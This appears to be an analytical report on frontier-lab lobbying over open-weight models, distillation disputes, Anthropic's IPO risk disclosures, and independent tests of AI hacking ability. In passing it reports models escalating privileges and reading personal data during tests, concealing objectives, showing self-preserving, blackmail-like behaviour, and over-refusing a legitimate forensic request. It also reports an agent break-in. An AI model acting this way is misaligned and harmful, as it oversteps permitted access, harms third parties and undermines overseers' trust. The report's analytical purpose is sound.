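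OpenAI and Anthropic were also lobbying at home for the government's planned reviews of advanced models to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI division, The Information reported. Some of those competitors wanted the reviews to focus on the two labs, whose models were the most capable. The labs' lobbying is close to a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, though they could fairly object to being the only ones reviewed. Federal filings give a rough idea of its scale. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That money also covered lobbying on other subjects, such as cybersecurity and safety standards.

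Also on 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared, because the export control kept it off the market for much of June. In that time, Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and used them to adjust a nearly finished model, but it probably could not have built a new one. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

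China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026, translated by Georgetown University's CSET), pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases and said the accusations "lack any actual evidence". It added, also without giving evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that American critics called distillation a standard technique and said Anthropic was poorly placed to complain because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

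By then most of the industry supported open weights. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights lower costs, let customers control their own data and help defenders find flaws. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that unlawful copying was a legitimate concern. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

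OpenAI had now both warned officials about open-weight models and signed a letter defending them. The two positions are compatible, since the letter opposed restrictions on open models as a category and OpenAI's complaints were mostly about China. Signing also required little of OpenAI. Forlini (2026) suggested in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models any company could sell.

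Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

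Amodei asked the government to take three other measures: stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

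His denial does not quite contradict the reporting on Anthropic's lobbying, because a company can seek restrictions on chips and copying without seeking a ban on open weights. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. The administration had considered sanctions and a trade blacklist, but backed away after the industry protested. In early August it left open models out of its framework for reviewing advanced AI, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

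The dates alone can't show that K3 prompted the warnings. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the government was due to finish its framework by 1 August. Either would have given the labs a reason to speak to officials that month.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). In August, Fortune (2026) summarised his argument as the claim that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which shuts out start-ups and open-source models.

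Sacks's argument also applies to rules that treat every developer alike. According to Benzinga (2026), he warned in August that officials might eventually hold open and closed models to the same safety standards despite their technical differences. A closed lab can pass a test by adding a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. If passing also requires that users cannot remove the safeguards, almost any powerful open-weight model will fail, however careful its developer.

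Anthropic replies that this difference is itself the danger. If attackers misuse a closed model, the lab can close their accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of a policy institute with no model to sell, raises the same concern. It reports that Hugging Face hosted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which users had deliberately removed the safeguards. Removing them takes little expertise or money. Users had made hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had delayed its release for extra safety tests.

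Supporters of open weights accept much of this but disagree about what to do. The letter's signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and wrote that developers can't control weights once they are released. The fact that weights can't be recalled is a good reason to test a model before release, but it doesn't justify a later ban, because attackers will keep their copies. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that a rushed ban would fail for this reason. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also in Just Security, called for testing all models for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, which is close to Amodei's proposal.

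Özcan and colleagues also defend open weights, which let start-ups and governments use tools they would otherwise have to rent, and let independent researchers study the models directly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". In July, Hugging Face urgently needed a model to analyse the records of the attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, closed models refused because they misidentified the request as an attack, and only the Chinese GLM-5.2 accepted it.

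### Who gains from openness

Most of the companies defending open weights had something to gain too. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so wider use of open-weight models could increase its sales (Shepard, 2026). It would also lose customers under the tighter chip controls that Amodei wants. The signatories included Fireworks AI, Together AI and Baseten, which sell access to open models. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a coding company that builds on other developers' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure, which is something we would all welcome".

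Meta gave up little by supporting open-weight models, since it had moved its own best models to closed access. Fast Company's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* called the contrast ironic and predicted that Muse Spark's weights were unlikely to become public soon. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This applies to supporters and critics alike, so commercial interest is no reason to believe one side over the other.

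### Evidence of motive

A warning is less likely to be a response to price pressure if the company gave it before the pressure began. There is some evidence of this kind for OpenAI, which withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019, when it had no paid model to protect. Its warnings about DeepSeek came only after R1. Amodei wrote that he had held his views "consistently for many years", but the essay he cited was six months old and came out a year after R1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out the company's concerns about Chinese AI in May, two months before K3. K3 therefore can't be the origin of those concerns, but earlier cheap Chinese models could be.

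It also matters whether a company's proposal would burden the company itself. The labs' requests differ greatly in this respect.

| Measure | Lab asking | Cost to that lab | Cost to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules for allied data centres that could ban some Chinese models | OpenAI, 2025 | None | Chinese developers lose customers |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic | Little or none | Chinese developers get less computing power |
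| Action against large-scale distillation | Anthropic | Little or none | Chinese developers lose a cheap way to improve models |
| Government reviews for more companies | OpenAI and Anthropic | None beyond what they already expected | Meta and SpaceX's AI division face delays |
| Mandatory safety tests for all highly capable models | Anthropic | Delays, and perhaps a blocked release | The same, and open-weight models may find the tests harder to pass |

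Anthropic's support for mandatory testing is the best evidence in its favour. In June it proposed that the government should be able to block advanced models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic would have been among the first to face such a block because it has some of the most capable models. It also refuses to sell Claude in China, which loses it customers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a lab can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, since its letter suggesting restrictions on Chinese models also asked the federal government to shield American developers from state safety laws.

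Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI suggests that price pressure can't fully explain the warnings. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of words about risk, regulation or restrictions in the companies' public statements in 2026. Such words made up 5 in every 1,000 from Anthropic and Amodei, and 0.6 in every 1,000 from OpenAI and Altman. Both labs faced the same cheap models. Anthropic relies more on business customers and may feel the pressure more, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Differences in belief, or in how each company wants the public to see it, are more likely causes.

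Neutral evaluators can help show whether a warning is true, though not why a company gave it. In July the British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking, which made the alarm about that model look premature. Evaluators can't check the distillation accusations in the same way, because testing a finished model seldom shows whose answers its developer trained it on. The best evidence is in Anthropic's and OpenAI's account records and in the Chinese companies' training data, and both sides have commercial reasons to keep that evidence private.

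## What labs tell investors

By October 2026 Anthropic had described the dangers of AI to customers, officials and journalists, most of whom had no legal claim against it if the description was misleading. On 26 October its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described them to potential investors. Anyone who loses money because of a misleading passage in a prospectus can sue the company. If fear of losing business to cheap models makes a lab exaggerate or hide its findings, the lab has the strongest reason to avoid doing so in its prospectus.

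### Liability and the incentive to warn

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact, or leaves out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. The company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares can all be liable, but only the directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they checked the document with reasonable care. If an investor bought shares at $83 and sold them at $60 after a hidden problem came out, the company could owe $23 a share, unless it proved that something else had caused the fall.

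A 1995 law gives companies whose shares already trade some protection when a forecast goes wrong, provided meaningful warnings accompanied it. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company going public has to rely on an older judge-made rule, under which a specific warning can stop a forecast from being misleading. Each extra warning adds some protection and takes almost no effort to add, so lawyers favour long lists.

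A risk factor, a warning about what could harm the investment, is on its own weak evidence that executives worry about that risk. Specific admissions are better evidence. Courts have allowed shareholders to sue Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for saying in their regular reports that something might happen when it already had, so lawyers have good reason to change "may" to "have" once the event happens.

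A false revenue figure in a prospectus could bring a lawsuit from everyone who bought the shares, but companies can argue for months about figures in the press. In April, for example, a leaked memo by OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged that Anthropic had overstated its revenue rate by billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

US law also limits what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering. The company can still publish ordinary information for customers, including launch posts and system cards, but its lawyers are likely to read them more carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for share offerings by the end of June 2026. If either changed how it wrote about danger that summer or autumn, the reason could be the coming offering rather than competition from open-weight models.

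### A resignation before the filing

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September made the prospectus harder to word. That week, one of his colleagues put the odds of AI causing human extinction at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would turn such fears into a risk factor.

A commentary on the news site The State of AI treated the resignation as a story about disclosure. It argued that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little downside, because doing so marked it as the safety-conscious lab, but that its officers and directors would now have to sign a description of the same risk.

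The resignation also increased the legal risk of saying too little. If Anthropic had left extinction out and its shares had later collapsed after an AI disaster, shareholders could have quoted its own researchers and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in court. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that concern about such risks exists even "within our organization". That wording fits the events of September, but Amodei's estimate alone would have given the lawyers reason to include it.

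### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow their makers' intentions "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic gives loss of control considerable attention in these passages, although such findings don't help sell a model.

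*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently one more than Anthropic had described in July. In one case, a model that could not abort an impossible task used a password it had found to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. It had offered similar reassurance in July, when a mistake would have had little consequence for it. The reassurance in the prospectus deserves more weight, because an unfounded one there can be expensive.

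Before filing publicly, Anthropic sent confidential drafts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which released them along with the final version. In *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, the journalist van Ess (2026) used AI and small programs to compare all seven versions. Anthropic wrote in the draft of 9 October that models "may exhibit" self-preserving behaviour, but in the public version it wrote that "models, including our own, have exhibited" such behaviour, including behaviour that resembled blackmail.

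Anthropic already had grounds for that edit before October. In May 2025, its system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. The draft was vaguer than that system card, published more than a year earlier, and the final version corrected this. The case law on risks that have already occurred would explain the correction, but the drafts don't show who asked for it. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after finishing a review before publishing its letters to a company, so any part it played in the change could become clear from mid-December.

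Another edit only updated the facts. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it "may receive" a formal demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. By the time Anthropic filed publicly, the agency had sent one.

Admissions like these are rare among the warnings. Anthropic used the word "may" 1,419 times and "could" 666 times, while van Ess found only 14 sentences that began "For example, in" followed by a date, and several of those described the same event. The events included the Chinese hacking campaign of September 2025, which had roughly 30 targets, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

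Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. Van Ess applied those percentages to Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and got between $814 million and $1.14 billion. The estimate doesn't measure how much of this use was dangerous, since a customer can break commercial terms without harming anyone. But a company trying to look careful would be unlikely to include it in a launch post, and Anthropic most likely told investors because of liability.

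In one passage of a filing to investors, Anthropic presented a dangerous capability as progress. It reported that Claude's score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software vulnerabilities, had risen from 40% with Opus 4.8 to 78% with Mythos 5 and 91% with Opus 5.5 in about four months. Elsewhere in the filing, it warned that people could use its models to write malware and attack infrastructure.

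### The price of candour, in Anthropic's own words

Anthropic also told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, but that delaying or limiting models could slow it relative to less constrained competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its stance could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports a further warning that the company's public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". Public Citizen's lawsuit, which relied on such statements, followed less than three weeks later.

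These passages are the best evidence so far that a closed lab weighs the commercial gains and losses of talking about danger. Anthropic told investors that its candour could bring customers but also lawsuits and regulation, which are the two sides of the break-even model. The passages do not prove that this calculation decides what Anthropic publishes, because a careful lawyer would have listed the same gains and losses for a company that always told the truth.

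The less constrained competitor in these warnings could be a Chinese developer that posts its weights, but it could also be OpenAI or xAI, so the warnings are not necessarily about the makers of cheap models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company said it would lose to its rivals if this failed. That describes a race for the best model, in which price matters less.

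### Copying, prices and cheap rivals

Anthropic's warnings to investors come closest to the economics of open-weight models in the passage on distillation. According to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said that third parties had tried to copy its models, including by querying them systematically, and might continue to do so. Such copying could make its products less distinctive, let competitors launch products at lower cost, reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls and raise national-security concerns. Anthropic added that competitors in countries with looser regulation might innovate and expand faster.

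In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation and argued for government action on grounds of safety and national security. It later told investors about lost differentiation and cheaper competitors as well. The two accounts are compatible, and a company that asked investors for money without mentioning the commercial threat could face a lawsuit. But officials who heard only the February version would have missed how much Anthropic stood to gain from the measures it wanted. In his July statement on open weights, Amodei was more candid about the commercial stakes than Anthropic had been in February.

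Falling prices would hurt Anthropic more than they would hurt many companies because it can't easily cut its costs. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Its customers, however, can reduce their use relatively quickly. Before the filing, most of the investors who spoke to 22V Research (2026) wanted to know the average price Anthropic received per million tokens. The firm suggested that a low figure might be good news, apparently because prices would have less far to fall.

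Those investors also worried that a government might restrict AI development after a large cyberattack, so a report of a new hacking skill could be bad news for them even if it won customers. A lab that wanted to both impress buyers and reassure shareholders would have to present the skill as impressive but under control.

Not all analysts regarded open-weight models as a serious threat. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note published in June, estimated that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months but argued that switching costs last longer. In its view, models from Meta and DeepSeek narrowed the gap in scores but did not replace the support and software integrations that keep large customers with Anthropic. If that is right, Anthropic's most valuable advantage over its competitors has little to do with frightening capabilities.

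Safeguards can weaken that advantage. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's prospectus discussed the problems caused by Fable's data retention. A company can avoid those problems by running an open-weight model itself, so a lab's precautions with a model it treats as dangerous can create a risk for investors by making open-weight substitutes more appealing.

### Sales pitch or understatement

The length of Anthropic's risk factors is weak evidence of how alarmed the company is. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public as Facebook in 2012, and Mills called them some of the wildest in IPO history. But prospectuses have grown, and a company with unusual technology and complicated governance has many risks to disclose. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its risk factors, though it has no comparable history of warning about extinction.

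Some readers see the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus as part of the sales pitch, since investors may conclude that technology capable of endangering humanity is also powerful enough to justify an enormous valuation. Altman had already complained that the alarm about Mythos was a sales pitch to customers. However, Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that the prospectus includes the warnings because securities law requires them.

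The material Anthropic designed to attract buyers is a better test of the sales-pitch reading. Its investor website opened with a passage from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Of the eleven chapters in its video for investors, one covered frontier and safety research. Others dealt with computing, strategy and finances, and three featured the customers Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and AIG. Anthropic seems to have sold its shares mainly on the benefits of AI and the size of its business.

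Unlike those who saw a sales pitch, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. His reading is a useful correction to the headlines, which picked the most dramatic phrases out of 240,000 words. But he regards extinction as a serious possibility, so he may have expected more emphasis than most readers would.

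Both readings can be partly right. Anthropic included the most extreme risk, which protects it in court, but gave it little space, which avoids frightening investors. Anthropic also told investors about its models' misbehaviour as well as their skill, which matters more for the selection hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, investors should have heard mostly about skill. But the law gave Anthropic less choice about what to disclose than it has in a launch post, so the prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic knew than of what it would have volunteered.

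A prospectus also covers a narrow range of harms. Chakravorti, who teaches business at Tufts University, objected that Anthropic had counted the losses AI could cause its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to other people. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. A danger that harms only outsiders and never leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost sale may not be a risk to the investment.

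### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 under the same law. In its prospectus, it warned about features of xAI's Grok model, including a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode. It said such modes carried "heightened risks", including misinformation and nonconsensual sexual images, and could lead to regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits. It also presented them as giving users more flexibility and control. Unlike Anthropic, which tells investors that its caution may attract customers, SpaceX was describing the dangers of a product that attracts them by being less cautious.

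The comparison between SpaceX and Anthropic is imperfect. SpaceX has rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI, so a danger from AI has to be larger before it matters to the company as a whole. SpaceX also went public before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while Anthropic's lawyers had three months to study that incident and the reaction to it before Anthropic filed publicly.

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law makes companies and their directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. Each company had a pressing problem largely unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist a year earlier, and Disney and other film studios were suing MiniMax over copyright. Both companies went public three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when open-weight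 models were much weaker at hacking. Even if they had written less than Anthropic about severe harm, that would not show that open-weight developers are less candid, because the difference could reflect the date, the law or the models.

### What an event study needs

Share prices offer another way to find out what capability news is worth. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share would have moved without the news and compare this with what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

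abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. Researchers estimate both from past prices, often over 100 or more trading days. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market rises by 1% on the day of an announcement. The share should rise by 1.5%. If it rises by 10%, the abnormal return is 8.5%, which may still be due to chance. If the share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 5%, an abnormal return needs to be nearly 10% to pass the usual test of significance.

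The method also works only if the news surprised investors, the time they learned it is known, and no other important news came out in the same period. Some unrelated news is tolerable in a study of many events, where it tends to average out, but not in a study of a single event.

The US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June comes fairly close to these conditions. It came on a Friday evening in Washington, when the Hong Kong stock market was closed. Gordon (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order could greatly increase the use of open models, and reported that Zhipu's shares jumped by more than 30%. The jump suggests that investors expected open-weight developers to gain when a government found a closed model too dangerous. A closed lab that reports a frightening finding may therefore lose sales to its cheaper competitors.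 But Zhipu's shares also fell by 35% in three days in July, so a large move in them is less remarkable than it would be for a company with a steadier share price.

The share prices of security companies are a poor guide to how investors read the Mythos announcement in April. A model that finds flaws easily could increase demand for protection, or it could do some of the work that security companies sell. Anthropic both described the model's abilities and named CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners that would get early access, so a rise in CrowdStrike's shares could reflect fear of attacks or the value of the partnership. The ceasefire in the Iran war came at about the same time and could have moved the whole market.

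### Anthropic's shares and the encryption papers

Anthropic increased the size and price of its offering. An amendment of 2 November left the number of shares and the price blank, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). On 10 November the company proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). It eventually sold 980 million at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. The warnings of catastrophe evidently did not deter these buyers, though the $1.5 trillion valuation was below the $2 trillion some had expected.

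| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| About 24 November | A week before the December high | About $82 |
| Late November | An unexplained link prompts fears about encryption | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its encryption papers | – |
| 1 December | Shares recover | Above $110 |

Pejic attributed the recovery to Anthropic joining an MSCI index of large companies and to news that its models "might have broken some quantum-encryption standards". The shares rose about 34%, which added roughly $500 billion to the company's market value at the number of shares implied by the offering. If the encryption news caused most of the rise, a report of a dangerous capability added more than about $250 billion.

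The finding was much less dramatic than that description. Unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Today's encryption relies partly on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, and the US government has adopted these two methods among the replacements meant to withstand one. Both use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack weakens that mathematics only slightly, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

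Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes a cryptographer at MIT who said that the attack would require quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Anthropic had investigated whether the method could threaten widely used security systems and concluded that it could not. Investors could still have valued the papers as evidence of the unreleased models' mathematical ability.

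An event study can't isolate that effect. Funds that track the MSCI index have to buy shares in any company that joins it, whatever the company publishes. Anthropic had sold only about 5% of its shares in the offering, so even modest extra demand could have moved the price a long way. If the wider market explains 2 percentage points of the 34% rise, any split of the other 32 between index funds' buying and the encryption news fits the price equally well.

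The timing also makes investors' reaction hard to measure. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a cryptic link set off the first fears days before the papers came out. Some investors may therefore have reacted to the rumour, and the papers may then have reassured them that encryption was safe. Anthropic's shares had also traded for only six days before 30 November, too few to estimate how they normally move. Researchers could make some progress by using minute-by-minute prices, or by looking at other companies that joined the index at the same time but had no encryption news.

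Even a clean result would show only what investors thought of the news, not why Anthropic published it. Anthropic wrote that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", which would be an odd choice for a company trying to profit from fear. By then it was also a listed company. A listed lab can gain a great deal from alarming news, but shareholders can sue it for deliberately or recklessly exaggerating, which gives it a new reason to describe its results accurately.

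## How outsiders check the claims, and what the public ends up knowing

Shareholders can sue a lab over a false claim that cost them money, but only after someone discovers that it was false. Closed labs decide who may test their best models and under what conditions, but outsiders can use open-weight models to check a lab's claims without its permission. When a lab announces that its new model has done something remarkable, anyone can download a cheaper model, give it the same task and publish the result. If the cheaper model succeeds, customers have less reason to pay the lab's price.

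This check depends on how much the lab has disclosed. Outsiders could try to reproduce the few Mythos flaws that Anthropic had described, but not the thousands it had reported only as a total.

### AISLE's test of the Mythos flaws

AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, ran such a test within two days of the announcement. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company took flaws Anthropic had showcased and extracted the short piece of code containing each one. It then asked cheap models, most of them open-weight, to look for security problems in that code. In the main tests, each model got a single request, with no tools and no way to run code.

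One flaw was a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system, whose code copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that the data fit. All eight models found it. The smallest, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The other flaw, a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, was much harder to spot. It depends on arithmetic that goes wrong when two numbers are very far apart, so a single value can pass two contradictory checks. Only OpenAI's larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, worked out the whole sequence, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but labelled the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concludes that no model is reliably the best at security work and that price is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

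Skeptics of Mythos quoted these results widely. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE told the models where to look and hinted at what to look for. Mythos Preview started from whole programs, which can contain hundreds of thousands of files. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the cheap models could do alone. But he argues that any well-designed scanning system, including Anthropic's, narrows the search before a model examines code closely.

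A second weakness emerged when a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in all six of its runs.

False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. Suppose one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model with those average error rates checks 10,000 pieces. It would find all 10 real flaws and report about 6,660 that don't exist. This exaggerates the problem, because the false-alarm rate comes from tests on repaired code, which looks almost identical to faulty code and is unusually easy to misjudge. Still, somebody has to sort the reports, and much of the value of a system like Anthropic's or AISLE's is that it sorts them before a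 programmer sees them.

AISLE's test provides the least evidence about attacks. Mythos Preview had exploited the FreeBSD flaw by splitting its attack across 15 network requests, because one request could not hold enough data. None of the cheap models proposed this, even after AISLE described the problem to them. Several proposed other methods, which AISLE did not test. Commey points out that a model that can replace another for finding flaws may not be able to replace it for breaking into a system.

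AISLE had a commercial reason to play Mythos down, because it sells a system and Fort argues that "the moat is the system, not the model". It later promoted that system under the headline "'Mythos' at Home, and It's Called AISLE". But the company also published its full transcripts, added the unflattering results on repaired code, and called Anthropic's findings real. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that AISLE had found six of the 18 flaws recently disclosed in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. That doesn't show what cheap models can do by themselves, because AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

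The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported a second study with similar results. Critics such as Marcus cited what open-weight models could do as a reason to worry less about Mythos. It is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic had something unique to sell, but it shouldn't make anyone feel safe. If models anyone can download could do much of the same work, attackers already had those models, and Anthropic's restrictions protected people less than they seemed to.

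### What government testers found

Government institutes can test closed models with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and has since run the same test on other models, both closed and open-weight.

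| Model | Weights | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Closed | 6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 17 |

These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. In February, AISI had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that pace. But the tests also show that OpenAI soon caught up with Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks in one set of tests, slightly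 more than Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The April version failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the May version completed it in three of ten attempts.

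AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to CAISI (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed one full attack, which showed that an open-weight model could take over a small, weakly defended network after someone gave it initial access.

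Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a 30% success rate has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so we can't conclude from the count of complete attacks that K3 was worse than the April version of Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure K3 is close to Opus 4.6.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, which the best models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests.

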